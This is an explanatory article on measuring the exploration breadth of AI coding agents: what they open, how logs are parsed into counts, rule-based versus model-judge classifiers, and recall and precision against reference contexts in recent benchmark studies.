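# How broadly AI agents explore their environment, and how this is measured

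## What it means for an agent to explore its environment

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues an action, such as a command on a computer, and reads the result. A run ends when the model stops issuing actions. The agent's environment is everything those actions can reach, such as a folder of documents, a code repository or a set of apps. People who give an agent a task rarely list what it should read first, so it opens some files and not others, and may or may not search the logs, the configuration or the history of past changes. Exploration breadth is the number of distinct sources, and of kinds of source, that an agent reads during one run.

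Researchers have counted several different things as exploration, and the software around a model inspects part of the environment for it, so the definition needs some explanation.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the model's tools, its standing instructions and the loop it runs in. OpenAI and Anthropic call this software a harness, but *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that starts a test environment and grades the result.

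Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a final message and the loop ends. The model can't read the disk directly, so it knows only what the prompt contains about the repository, plus anything it remembers about the project from training.

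The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. This is counted in tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one). Recent Claude models have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, so the prompt no longer contains the exact text of files the agent read earlier.

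Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through an example session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a user types "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh". (A 401 is the code a web server returns when it rejects a login.) Before the user types anything, the scaffold has already loaded about 7,850 tokens into the model's context. They contain general instructions, the names of available tools, notes saved from earlier sessions, the working directory and operating system, and a file called CLAUDE.md, where the developers describe the project's conventions. The scaffold also adds the current branch and the most recent commits (the latest entries in the version history).

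At this point the model has not seen a line of the program. It does not know which file handles logins, whether any tests cover token refresh, or what the server logs contain. It has to go and look:

| Action | What comes into view | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read `auth.ts` | the main login code | 2,400 |
| Read `tokens.ts` | a module that `auth.ts` imports | 1,100 |
| Read `middleware.ts` | a further part of the login flow | 1,800 |
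| Read `auth.test.ts` | the existing tests | 1,600 |
| Search for "refreshToken" | matching lines from across the codebase | 600 |
| Edit `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | the fix and a new test | 1,000 |
| Run the tests | test output | 1,200 |

Anthropic chose representative token counts for the illustration. The bug is that the program invalidates a token too early, so the agent reorders the steps.

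The full record of a run like this is its trajectory. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where each t is a thought the model writes down, each a is an action and each r is the result of that action. Nearly every measure of exploration starts from trajectories. The same model can produce quite different trajectories depending on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks and works before it answers. Anthropic recommends low effort for jobs like listing files or running a single search. The number of files an agent opens therefore depends on its model, scaffold and effort level, and a comparison between two models has to hold the scaffold and effort level fixed or at least report them.

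### Listing, opening, noticing, acting

In the example, the agent does four things with `auth.ts` that are easy to confuse. It learns that the file exists. It opens the file, which puts the contents in the prompt. It then points out the early invalidation in its written analysis. Finally, it changes the code.

Any of these stages can happen without the next. An agent that runs `ls` in a large folder may see a thousand file names but none of the files' contents. It may open a file and then write nothing that reflects what it read. It may remark on something odd and continue without changing its approach. Reading a file can still be useful when the final stage is missing. The agent in the example never edits `middleware.ts`, but opening it may have ruled out a cause.

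Published studies divide this sequence at different points, so their terms are not directly comparable. Bouzenia and Pradel's "Explore" category covers listing, navigating and reading files, so a high figure could mean forty opened files or forty directory listings. Engländer and colleagues hid the complete answer to a task in the agent's environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. They recorded a "discovery" when a command showed the agent the planted answer, and for a file, seeing its name in a listing was enough. They recorded an "interaction" when a later command referred to the file, whether to read it or to run it. Discovery there corresponds to listing, and interaction covers both opening and acting. In their tests with simulated everyday apps, "discovery" instead means that the agent has displayed help text describing a command that returns the solution,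 so it has already read a description of what is available. The discovery and interaction rates differ greatly.

Noticing is the hardest of the four to measure, since no command corresponds to it. Engländer and colleagues had a second language model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting and judge whether the agent had mentioned the planted answer. This method is reasonable, but it can miss cases where the agent takes the answer into account without writing about it.

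### Breadth, and what it leaves out

Breadth is a count of what an agent opens, because opening a file leaves a plain entry in the trajectory. Listing files takes too little effort to mean much, noticing leaves no reliable trace, and acting depends as much on the task as on what the agent looked at. The agent with the login bug opened four files of two kinds, program code and tests. It opened no configuration files or logs and did not search the version history. An agent that opened forty program files and nothing else would have ten times the file count but one fewer kind, so the definition includes kinds as well as numbers.

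Searches are hard to classify. The search for "refreshToken" printed lines from unopened files, so the agent saw more than the files' names but less than their full contents.

Depth is how closely the agent reads one source, and it is separate from breadth. A plain count of files is the same whether the agent prints all of `auth.ts` or twenty lines of it. The scaffold sometimes limits how much of a source the agent sees. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran one of their agents with command output cut off at 2,000 tokens. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the agent attaches a question to a read request and gets back a filtered version of the file. The instructions include a warning that the filter may drop details.

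The number of steps in a run is the measure people most often mistake for breadth of exploration. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten language models small folders of public-service records and up to 50 turns each. With the instruction "Do what you want.", Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once and finished at turn 9. Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns, and at turn 50 it re-read the README it had opened at turn 1. A typical run of Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. Judged by length, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the least of the three, even though it read every file. Across all their runs, agents spent 27.3% of turns re-reading files and only 7.9% reading the records themselves for the first time.

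Step counts also depend on what a scaffold treats as one step. On a set of 300 GitHub bug reports, Gloaguen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 54 steps on average in Claude Code, while GPT-5.2 took 12.5 in Codex. One shell command can print five files at once, and an agent that works this way takes fewer steps, so these averages don't show that Claude opened four times as many files.

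Delegation makes exploration harder to measure. In a later part of the Claude Code session, the user asks for research on session timeouts, and the agent hands the job to a subagent, a second copy of the loop with its own context window. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. This makes the run as a whole broader, but the files never enter the main model's context, so a study that logs only the main conversation will miss them.

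### What "unprompted" requires

Much of the interest in breadth is about unprompted exploration, which is inspection an agent does without a request from the user or an instruction in the scaffold. Purely unprompted exploration is rarer than one might expect.

The user's wording is the most obvious influence on what an agent reads. If the request is "fix the bug in auth.ts", the agent opens `auth.ts` because the user named it. Anthropic advises users to be this specific so that the agent reads fewer files. Vaguer prompts can ask for exploration directly, as two of Kozachek and Srivastava's did: "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." An agent that reads files after either prompt is at least partly following instructions, so the term "exploration" fits better when the agent is told "You have no assigned task."

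Some instructions to explore come from the agent's scaffold, and the user may never see them. Most research on coding agents uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the common scaffolds for it include a recommended workflow. The one for mini-SWE-agent, which *Lita* (2025) reproduces and criticises for constraining the agent's actions, opens with "Analyze the codebase by finding and reading relevant files". The SWE-agent instructions in *OmniCode* (2026) suggest much the same thing. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) prints a more demanding prompt in the style of OpenHands, another popular scaffold. It has an exploration phase, in which the agent must search for relevant methods, classes and error messages and identify every file related to the problem, and a later test-writing phase, in which the agent is told to look at the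 existing test files. The prompt in *SWE-Pruner* includes the words "read widely first".

An agent that reads many files after being told to "find relevant files" is following directions, but it still decides which files are relevant and whether there are two or twenty of them. It therefore makes sense to label each file read, rather than the whole run, as prompted or unprompted. If the agent is investigating a login bug, opening the login code counts as prompted, while opening last month's deployment log probably does not, unless something in the bug report points to it.

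Scaffolds also load some material automatically, without the agent choosing it. CLAUDE.md and the recent commits were in the prompt before the login session began, and the scaffold added two files of project rules when the agent opened files that matched certain patterns. Anthropic notes that Claude Code also re-reads up to five files by itself after it summarises a long conversation, and a naive count could credit these to the agent. The first internal version of Claude Code relied much more on automatic loading. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts that the scaffold indexed the codebase, picked out snippets and gave them to the model before each response, until the team replaced this with a search tool. Under the old design, how broadly the model saw the codebase depended largely on the index.

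Whether reading a text counts as exploration can depend on whether the agent has to open it itself. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares several ways of giving an agent background on a repository. One puts the full text of AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for coding agents, into the prompt. Another only points the agent to a set of wiki pages, which it then has to open. Automatic loading can also cause more reading. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents searched and read more files when a guidance file was present, and that GPT-5.1 mini searched for the guidance file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the scaffold had already put it in the prompt.

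Training does not count as prompting in this sense, because if it did, nothing a model does would be unprompted. For example, if a developer has trained a model to check the logs by habit, and it checks them in a run where nobody mentions logs, the check is unprompted.

### Why breadth is worth measuring

One reason is task success. The repositories in Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark contain 3,337 files on average, and the human developers' fixes edit an average of 2.5 of them. An agent has to find those few files, and in 97% of runs it touched at least one of them. So if wider reading helps on tasks like these, it must mostly help in ways other than finding where to make the fix, such as by showing what else depends on the code.

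Reading files also costs money, because a file stays in the prompt after the agent opens it and the scaffold sends it to the model again at every later step. Providers reduce this cost by reusing earlier computation. Bolin explains that without this reuse, the computation would grow with the square of the conversation's length. In the experiments with guidance files, files written by a language model raised costs by 20 to 23% and brought no significant change in the share of tasks solved. The agents also ran more tests, so reading doesn't account for all of the increase, but the result is a reason not to assume that more exploration is better.

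Breadth matters for safety mainly because it roughly limits which facts in an environment can affect what the agent does. An agent that never opens a file cannot heed a warning in it or follow a malicious instruction in it. Some facts require reading more than one file. For example, Kozachek and Srivastava's public-service folders include shortfalls that become visible only when the reader compares two records. The limit is only rough because automatically loaded text and memories from training can also affect the agent.

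### Two questions

It is hard to tell whether newer models explore more broadly than older ones, because new models tend to arrive with new scaffolds and default settings that could also broaden exploration. Anthropic reports that over about a year Claude went from hardly being able to gather its own context to searching through several layers of files. This is a developer's impression without counts, and Claude's tools changed in the same period.

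The other question is whether reinforcement learning on agentic tasks makes agents explore more. In this training, a model acts over many steps in an environment and is usually rewarded only for the final result, such as passing tests, and not for opening files. Training should strengthen wide reading if it helps the model solve more tasks. But if the model can learn where answers usually are, training could just as well make it look only there.

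## Counting what an agent opens

Answering both questions requires counting what agents open. Researchers who use different rules to turn the same logs into counts can get quite different results, and may even disagree about which of two models reads more.

### From log to number

The first step is to parse the log, splitting it into separate actions and pairing each action with its result. Scaffolds write their logs in different formats, so *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate parser for each of three coding agents. One agent kept only a plain text log, so its parser matched each output to the most recent command before it. Pairing matters because a failed read shows the agent only an error message. nilenso's blog post *Trajectory shapes*, which labels every step of 730 runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, reports 994 failed attempts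 by GPT-5 to read or list files from the shell, against 23 by Sonnet. Counting attempted commands would therefore inflate GPT-5's total far more than Sonnet's.

One line of shell input can also contain several commands. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results, splits each line at operators such as `&&` before classifying the pieces. Splitting makes a large difference to the totals. The successful runs in *FACET* (2026) contain 39,136 shell commands in 15,075 turns, about 2.6 per turn. Studies also disagree on what a step is. Bouzenia and Pradel group each thought, action and result into a triple, while Majgaonkar and colleagues count the three separately, so a run of 20 triples would be 60 steps long.

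Next, the parser classifies each action as a listing, a search, a read, an edit or a test run. It can't rely on the command's name alone, because `cat notes.txt` prints a file but `cat > notes.txt` writes one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 88,208 uses of `cat` in its corpus and found that 49.1% read a file and 50.9% wrote one. A parser that counted every `cat` as a read would therefore roughly double the number of `cat` reads. Bouzenia and Pradel mapped known tools to categories automatically and labelled the remaining actions by hand. They left 8.3% of actions out of the later analysis because these fitted none of their eight categories.

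For each read, the parser then extracts the file's path and puts it in a standard form so that it can remove duplicates. Running `cat dates.py` inside the folder `src` opens the same file as running `cat src/dates.py` one level up, so the parser has to track the agent's current folder. It also needs a rule for which files belong to the environment. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes temporary files, generated logs and version-control data. Excluding temporary files is sensible, since an agent that reads back a script it has just written hasn't explored anything. Excluding logs makes less sense if the aim is to measure breadth.

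Each remaining source is classified by kind. Six kinds cover most of what a coding agent can inspect: source code, tests, configuration, documentation, logs and version history. Most sources can be classified by file name (`test_export.py` is a test, `README.md` is documentation), but agents usually read version history through commands such as `git log`, so it has to be identified from the command. Some files fit two kinds. For example, `setup.py` is a program that also configures how a project installs, and nilenso classifies it as configuration.

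### A worked example

Suppose a nightly export writes its dates in the wrong time zone, and an agent fixes the bug in 20 steps using typical commands.

| Step | Action | Class | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | listing | |
| 2 | `ls src` | listing | |
| 3 | `cat src/export.py` | read | source code, new |
| 4 | `cat src/dates.py` | read | source code, new |
| 5 | `cat config/settings.toml` | read | configuration, new |
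| 6 | `grep ERROR logs/export.log` | search | log |
| 7 | `ls tests` | listing | |
| 8 | `cat tests/test_export.py` | read | test, new |
| 9 | `git log --oneline src/dates.py` | search | version history |
| 10 | `cat src/scheduler.py` | read | source code, new |
| 11 | `cat src/dates.py` | read | re-read |
| 12 | change `src/dates.py` | edit | |
| 13 | run the tests | test run | |
| 14 | `cat src/export.py` | read | re-read |
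| 15 | change `src/export.py` | edit | |
| 16 | `cat src/report.py` | read | source code, new |
| 17 | change `src/report.py` | edit | |
| 18 | `cat src/dates.py` | read | re-read |
| 19 | change `tests/test_export.py` | edit | |
| 20 | run the tests | test run | |

Let n be the number of steps, R the number of reads, D the number of distinct files read, E the number of edits, f the step of the first edit, and K the number of kinds covered. Here n = 20, R = 9, D = 6, E = 4 and f = 12, and K = 5 because the agent opened no documentation.

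| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files opened | D | 6 |
| Share of kinds covered | K / 6 | 5/6 |
| Re-read share | (R − D) / R | 3/9 = one third |
| Reads per edit | R / E | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Distinct files per edit | D / E | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Share of steps before the first edit | (f − 1) / n | 11/20 = 55% |

The six distinct files don't include the log or the version history, since the agent reached both through searches. Counting them as sources would raise the total to eight. The count also depends on how the developers organised the project, because the same code could be in one long file or ten short ones.

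The share of kinds covered includes the log and the history, but an agent that sees a single matching line from `export.log` gets the same full credit for logs as one that reads the whole file. If a project has no documentation, no agent can score six out of six, so dividing by the number of kinds that exist in the environment is fairer.

The re-read share only sometimes measures wasted effort. At step 18, for example, the agent reads `dates.py` again after changing it, which is a way of checking its own work. Scaffolds also cause some re-reading. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that can replace old command output with a short instruction to re-read the file or re-run the command if the agent needs the text again. An agent that follows this instruction isn't wasting effort, because the text is no longer in its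 prompt. The scaffold also rejects edits made with its editing tool unless the agent has opened the whole file with its reading tool. It doesn't track reads made with `cat`, so an agent that has already printed the file with `cat` must open it again before using the editing tool.

Reads per edit depends on the size of the edits. If the agent had made its four changes in one script, the ratio would have been 9 instead of 2.25, with the same reading. The ratio is also undefined for a run with no edits, and a study that drops such runs excludes those where an agent read a lot and changed nothing.

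The share of steps before the first edit depends partly on how many steps follow it. Twenty more test runs at the end of the example would lower the share from 55% to 27.5%. The share also depends on what counts as an edit. Li and colleagues count the creation of any file as an edit, while nilenso has a separate class for scripts that reproduce a bug. If an agent writes such a script at step 4 and first changes the program at step 12, the share is 15% under Li and colleagues' rule and 55% under nilenso's. Such cases must be common, because the SWE-agent instructions that nilenso reprints tell the agent to write a reproduction script before editing the source.

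### From one run to many

Agents don't open the same files every time, so it also helps to count distinct files over repeated runs of one task. If Fᵢ is the set of files that run i opens, the count over k runs is

Uₖ = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ|.

If a second run of the export task opened five files, four of them the same as before, U₂ would be 7, while the average per run would be 5.5. A large gap between the two numbers means that the agent looks in different places on different attempts, though each attempt may still be narrow. Uₖ never decreases as k increases, so comparisons between agents need the same number of runs.

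More seriously, averaging over tasks can reverse a comparison when the tasks differ in difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows this for trajectory length. For every agent in that study, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Among runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. File counts could reverse in the same way, so a comparison of two agents should use the same tasks and average within each task first.

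Some measured differences between agents are noise. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, estimated how often noise alone produces a significant difference by comparing agents with themselves. They had five runs per task from each combination of model, scaffold and settings. They randomly split four of the five runs into two halves and compared the halves, repeating this with 100 random splits. The share of actions spent on listing, searching and reading differed significantly in 6.0% of the comparisons, about the rate expected by chance with a 95% confidence interval. But at least one of the six measures they tracked differed significantly in 30.5% of the comparisons, so one significant difference among half a dozen measures is weak evidence that two agents explore differently.

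The measures can still detect real differences between agents. Among 60 pairs of agents with the same scaffold, different models and nearly equal success rates, every pair differed on at least two of the six measures. When an agent was compared with itself, this happened in only 6.4% of comparisons.

### Where the rules disagree

An agent can see parts of a file by searching it. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an agent that works through long documents mainly with search commands such as `grep`, so only excerpts enter the model's context. Studies differ in how they count such searches. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) classes `grep` and `ls` as searches, not reads, while Li and colleagues count a file if its contents have appeared on screen, even if a search put them there.

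nilenso's counts show how much depends on this choice. Adding up its categories gives about 15,450 reads for GPT-5 and 12,390 for Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5 seems to read more. Sonnet, however, ran about 10,260 searches of file contents, and GPT-5 about 6,510. If every such search counted as a read, Sonnet would be slightly ahead, with about 22,640 to GPT-5's 21,960. That would be too generous, since some searches find nothing or print only file names. The safest approach is to report two numbers, one for files the agent opened and one for files it saw only in search results.

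**Scripts that read many files.** An agent can write a short program that opens fifty files and prints one line. The log may show only a single command, `python scan.py`, with no file names. *FACET* reports that its parser can't fully recover operations that a script generates as it runs, and `python3` is one of the three commands that together make up 69.5% of all commands in its successful runs. Recording file access in the operating system would catch all fifty files, but it would also count the hundreds of files that an ordinary test run loads. If breadth means what the agent sees, it should be measured from the script's printed output, which here is one line, rather than from the number of files opened.

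In nilenso's data, at least half of Sonnet's reads and 40% of GPT-5's showed only part of a file. A plain file count treats partial and full reads alike, but partial reads inflate the re-read share, because an agent that reads a long file in three pieces appears to have re-read it twice. To account for this, Badertdinov and Golubev label each read as either a direct read or a continuation of an earlier one. Where the log records line numbers, a researcher could also count the distinct lines shown.

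**Reads by subagents.** *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, leaves Claude Code's subagents out of its table of tool use. Claude Code was the only scaffold in the test that started any subagents, so the omission lowers only its counts. A study with access to the subagents' logs can report separate counts for the main agent and the whole run.

**Files the scaffold loads.** Files that the scaffold puts in the prompt, such as CLAUDE.md, belong in a separate count from the files the agent opens. If the agent opens one of them, that is a re-read, but a parser that looks only at the agent's commands will record it as a new file.

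### Rules or a model judge

The classifiers above all use rules that match patterns in commands and file names. The alternative is a model judge, a language model that reads each step and picks a label. Several studies have measured how closely a classifier agrees with a reference.

Badertdinov and Golubev compared their rules with labels from six language models, using a label as the reference only if at least five models chose it. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label actions, then had three people label a sample of the same runs. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares labels from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with those of one human annotator. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a vocabulary of 10 broad actions and 46 narrower ones, and compared how a language model and one team member applied it. The table below uses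 kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

| Study | Classifier | Sample | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and Golubev | rules | 500 actions | 82.4% on type of action, 77.0% on role of file, 96.6% on direct read or continuation |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 15,610 labels | about 94.2%, kappa 0.929 |
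| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | GPT-OSS-120B | 56 steps | kappa 0.43 for retrieval, 0.11 for grounding |
| Gao and colleagues | language model | 20 sentences | kappa 0.74 for broad actions, 0.71 for narrower ones |

The samples and labels differ too much for these figures to show that judges beat rules. Badertdinov and Golubev deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so their rules may well do better on an ordinary log. But they had no human labels, and language models may share the same mistakes. The 77.0% for the role of a file is the most worrying figure for measuring breadth. The parser mainly had to tell tests from other files, and telling six kinds apart is harder. The check also covered only actions the parser had found, so it can't show how many reads the parser missed inside scripts.

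Fan and colleagues report the best agreement figure, but part of it comes from an easy task. In the bug-fixing runs, their judge labeled reading, searching and listing all as "localize", so agreement there doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a read from a search. The labels do separate the two in their other benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, where agreement ranged from 79.8% to 97.3% depending on the annotator.

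GPT-OSS-120B did much worse. It marked 5 of the 56 steps as retrieval, while the human marked 11, so a count based on its labels would have missed more than half of the retrieval steps. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a judge's accuracy in one study can't be assumed in another. The check by Gao and colleagues is less relevant because its 20 sentences came from research papers about agents, not logs. It does show that people also find fine distinctions difficult, since two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.87 on broad actions but 0.72 on narrower ones. Four people who applied Kozachek and Srivastava's nine turn labels reached 0.88.

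Rules seem better than a judge for counting opened files. The text of a command usually shows whether it printed a file, and a rule gives the same answer every time with almost no compute. Other researchers can also read the rules and find errors. A judge is more useful for determining why an agent did something, such as whether it re-read a file to check an edit or because it had lost track. It could also label the scripts and unusual commands that the rules can't handle, if someone checks a sample by hand.

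### Configuration, logs and history

None of these studies counts reads of configuration, logs and version history as three separate classes. nilenso comes closest, with a class for configuration files that includes 26 reads by Sonnet 4.5 (about 0.2% of its reads) and 206 by GPT-5 (about 1.3%). Both counts are probably too low, because nilenso puts files printed with shell commands in a separate class, which seems to include configuration files opened with `cat`.

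For version history, nilenso puts `git log`, `git show` and `git status` in one class, which contains 652 actions by Sonnet and 23 by GPT-5. Many of Sonnet's 652 may be checks on its own recent changes, because `git status` mostly lists those and nilenso groups the whole class with cleaning up at the end of a run. The counts may therefore overstate how much more Sonnet consults a project's past. Log files have no class of their own, so `tail server.log` would count as an ordinary shell read.

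The other schemes are less detailed. Badertdinov and Golubev separate tests from other files, so configuration is mixed in with source code, and they group `git diff`, `git status` and `git show` as workspace inspection. For command-line tasks, Fan and colleagues label `git` as "General / other", along with `echo` and `rm`. Li and colleagues exclude generated logs and version-control data from their file counts.

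The published figures therefore can't show whether an agent that opens more files also consults more kinds of source. Badertdinov and Golubev have released their parser and a set of labelled trajectories, and nilenso has released its code and data, so a researcher could find out without new experiments by adding a few rules for the missing classes and running the count again.

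## Comparing what was opened with what the task needed

An agent that opens ten files before a one-line fix may be checking everything the line affects, or it may not know where to look. The number of files doesn't show which, so researchers compare what the agent opened with a reference context, meaning the files, functions or lines they believe the task needed. The result depends heavily on the reference, and the same runs can look wasteful by one reference and too narrow by another.

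### Recall and precision

If O is the set of files the agent opened and N is the reference context, then

recall = |O ∩ N| / |N| and precision = |O ∩ N| / |O|.

Recall is the share of the reference that the agent opened, and precision is the share of what it opened that belongs to the reference.

In the export example, the agent opened six files: `export.py`, `dates.py`, `settings.toml`, `test_export.py`, `scheduler.py` and `report.py`. Suppose the project's developers fixed the same bug by changing `export.py`, `dates.py` and a third file, `invoice.py`, which the agent never opened. If the reference is those three files, recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/6.

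The same run can score differently at the level of functions. Say the developers changed four functions, two in `dates.py` and one in each of the other two files they changed. The agent printed its six files in full, so it saw 40 functions, including three of the four that mattered. Recall is 3/4, but precision is only 3/40, or 7.5%, because printing a whole file takes one command but every irrelevant function in the file lowers precision.

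Opening another file cannot lower recall, but it lowers precision whenever the file is outside the reference. An agent that opened the entire repository would have perfect recall but very low precision, so studies usually report both.

### Three ways to build a reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the set of files that the developers' fix changed. *TRAJEVAL* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. The tasks were 500 Python bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 382 tasks in four programming languages from PolyBench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, a fix changes 1.4 files on average. The agents viewed between 7.8 and 9.5 files per task, depending on the scaffold, with a recall of 0.72 to 0.78 and a precision of 0.08 to 0.12. The paper concludes that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary, and 17 to 25 times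 more functions.

The figure of 8 to 12 seems to be one divided by the precision, or the number of files an agent viewed divided by the number of reference files it found. Missing a reference file therefore makes an agent look more wasteful. Dividing the files viewed by the 1.4 files in the reference instead gives a ratio of about 5.6 to 6.8.

It is also unclear which models these averages describe. The table that compares scaffolds lists 30.7 tool calls per task for SWE-agent, 24.2 for OpenHands and 13.5 for LiveSWEAgent, a scaffold that offers only a shell. These averages are for GPT-5 alone, and in SWE-agent the other six models all made more calls. The recall figures probably cover several models, because GPT-5 opened at least one changed file in 490 of 500 tasks in SWE-agent, which is hard to reconcile with an average recall of 0.78. The file counts could cover GPT-5 alone or several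 models, so they don't show how many files GPT-5 or any other single model opens.

A second approach is to have people mark the code a task needs. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers started from the known fix and traced the functions, classes and data that the changed code depends on. GPT-5 then attempted the fix five times, given only the marked code. If at least one attempt passed the tests, the marked code counted as sufficient, and a second developer removed anything that looked redundant. This took about 40 minutes per issue. Across the 1,136 tasks, the marked code averages four files, 20 functions or classes and 460 lines. The selection favoured hard tasks whose fixes touch many files, so the average of four files can't be compared directly with the 1.4 above.

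Four models attempted 500 of these tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that works through shell commands. The number of lines read is the average number of reading steps multiplied by the average lines per step.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Lines read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | about 700 | 47.2% |
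| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 | about 430 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.53 | about 200 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 | about 270 | 40.2% |

*ContextBench* reports higher recall than precision at the level of lines for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but higher precision than recall at every level for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. This contradicts its conclusion that all the models favour recall over precision. GPT-5 read more than twice as many lines as Devstral 2 but took six reading steps per task, compared with 22 for Devstral 2.

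These scores cover only the code each agent said it had used, which it had to list just before submitting a fix. The agents left out between 18% and 44% of the reference code they had seen, so recall over everything they opened would be higher, and precision would probably be lower.

The third approach builds the reference from other agents' successful runs. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 848 issues, each with at least two successful runs by strong models. For each issue, the researchers took the lines that every successful run had read. A language model then proposed adding passages that only some runs had read but that seemed important, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The reference averages 1,578 lines across 4.3 files, about three times as many files as the fixes change (1.4 on average).

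Zhang and colleagues then asked agents for the five regions of code most relevant to an issue, where a region is a range of lines in one file. Five general-purpose coding agents using GPT-5.4, including Claude Code and Codex, named 64% to 68% of the reference files but covered only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. Zhang and colleagues take the low line recall as a sign that agents don't explore broadly enough. That may be true, but five regions is a tight limit when the reference runs to 1,578 lines, and an agent may have read far more than it returned. CoSIL, a specialised tool for locating bugs, covered 79% of the lines, apparently by returning whole files.

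| | Kim and colleagues | *ContextBench* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | files the fix changed | code that developers traced from the fix | lines that successful runs read |
| Files in the reference, on average | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| What the score covers | everything the agent viewed | code the agent listed at the end | five regions the agent returned |
| File recall | 0.72–0.78 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.64–0.68 |
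| Precision | 0.08–0.12 (files) | 0.34–0.75 (files) | 0.49–0.60 (lines) |

File recall is similar in all three studies, but precision differs. Kim and colleagues report a file precision of 0.12 for SWE-agent and 0.08 for OpenHands, while *ContextBench* reports 0.54 and 0.40. The tasks and models differ somewhat, but much of this four- to fivefold gap must come from the larger reference and from scoring a final list instead of everything the agent viewed.

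### Do agents read too much?

An agent may need to read code that the correct fix doesn't change, but the claim that agents inspect 8 to 12 times too many files is based on counting only the changed files as needed. In one failure that *ContextBench* describes, an agent fixing a bug in Requests, a popular Python library, had to build a `CaseInsensitiveDict` object. It read two of the class's methods but not its constructor, so it passed the constructor the wrong kind of data and 26 tests failed. The correct fix adds one line elsewhere and leaves the class unchanged, so a reference made of changed code would omit the constructor and treat reading it as waste.

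In another case, an agent read too little of the code. It had to fix how the web framework Django handles time zones across several kinds of database. It found the MySQL code and saw the folders for SQLite and Oracle in a listing, but never opened those folders. It fixed only MySQL, even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

Widening the reference can greatly change the scores for the same run. Suppose the export task also needed `settings.toml`, which sets the time zone, and `test_export.py`, which shows the expected dates. The reference now has five files, and the agent opened four of them. Precision doubles from 2/6 to 4/6, and recall rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

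Kim and colleagues tried something similar on their real runs. They expanded the reference to include the functions that directly call the changed functions, the functions that the changed functions call, and the files that contain them. The reference grew to about 12 files per task, and average file recall over all the runs fell from 0.76 to 0.29, so by this standard the agents had missed most of what they should have read. A recall of 0.29 on 12 files is about 3.5 relevant files out of the eight or nine viewed, which would put precision at around 0.4 instead of 0.1. This estimate is very rough because it multiplies averages over different sets of runs, but precision clearly rises.

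Kim and colleagues prefer the narrow reference for their main results. They argue that an agent certainly needs any file it has to change, while the wide reference includes files that are merely useful. This is a good reason to measure recall against the narrow reference, since missing a changed file is a real failure, but not to call every other file unnecessary. They describe the narrow reference as a lower bound on what an agent needs to inspect and the wide one as an upper bound, so measuring over-exploration against the narrow reference will exaggerate it.

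The function counts are even less convincing. A file that needs fixing contains 102 functions on average, but a fix changes about two functions in total. An agent that opened only the right file and printed all of it would therefore have a function precision of around 2%.

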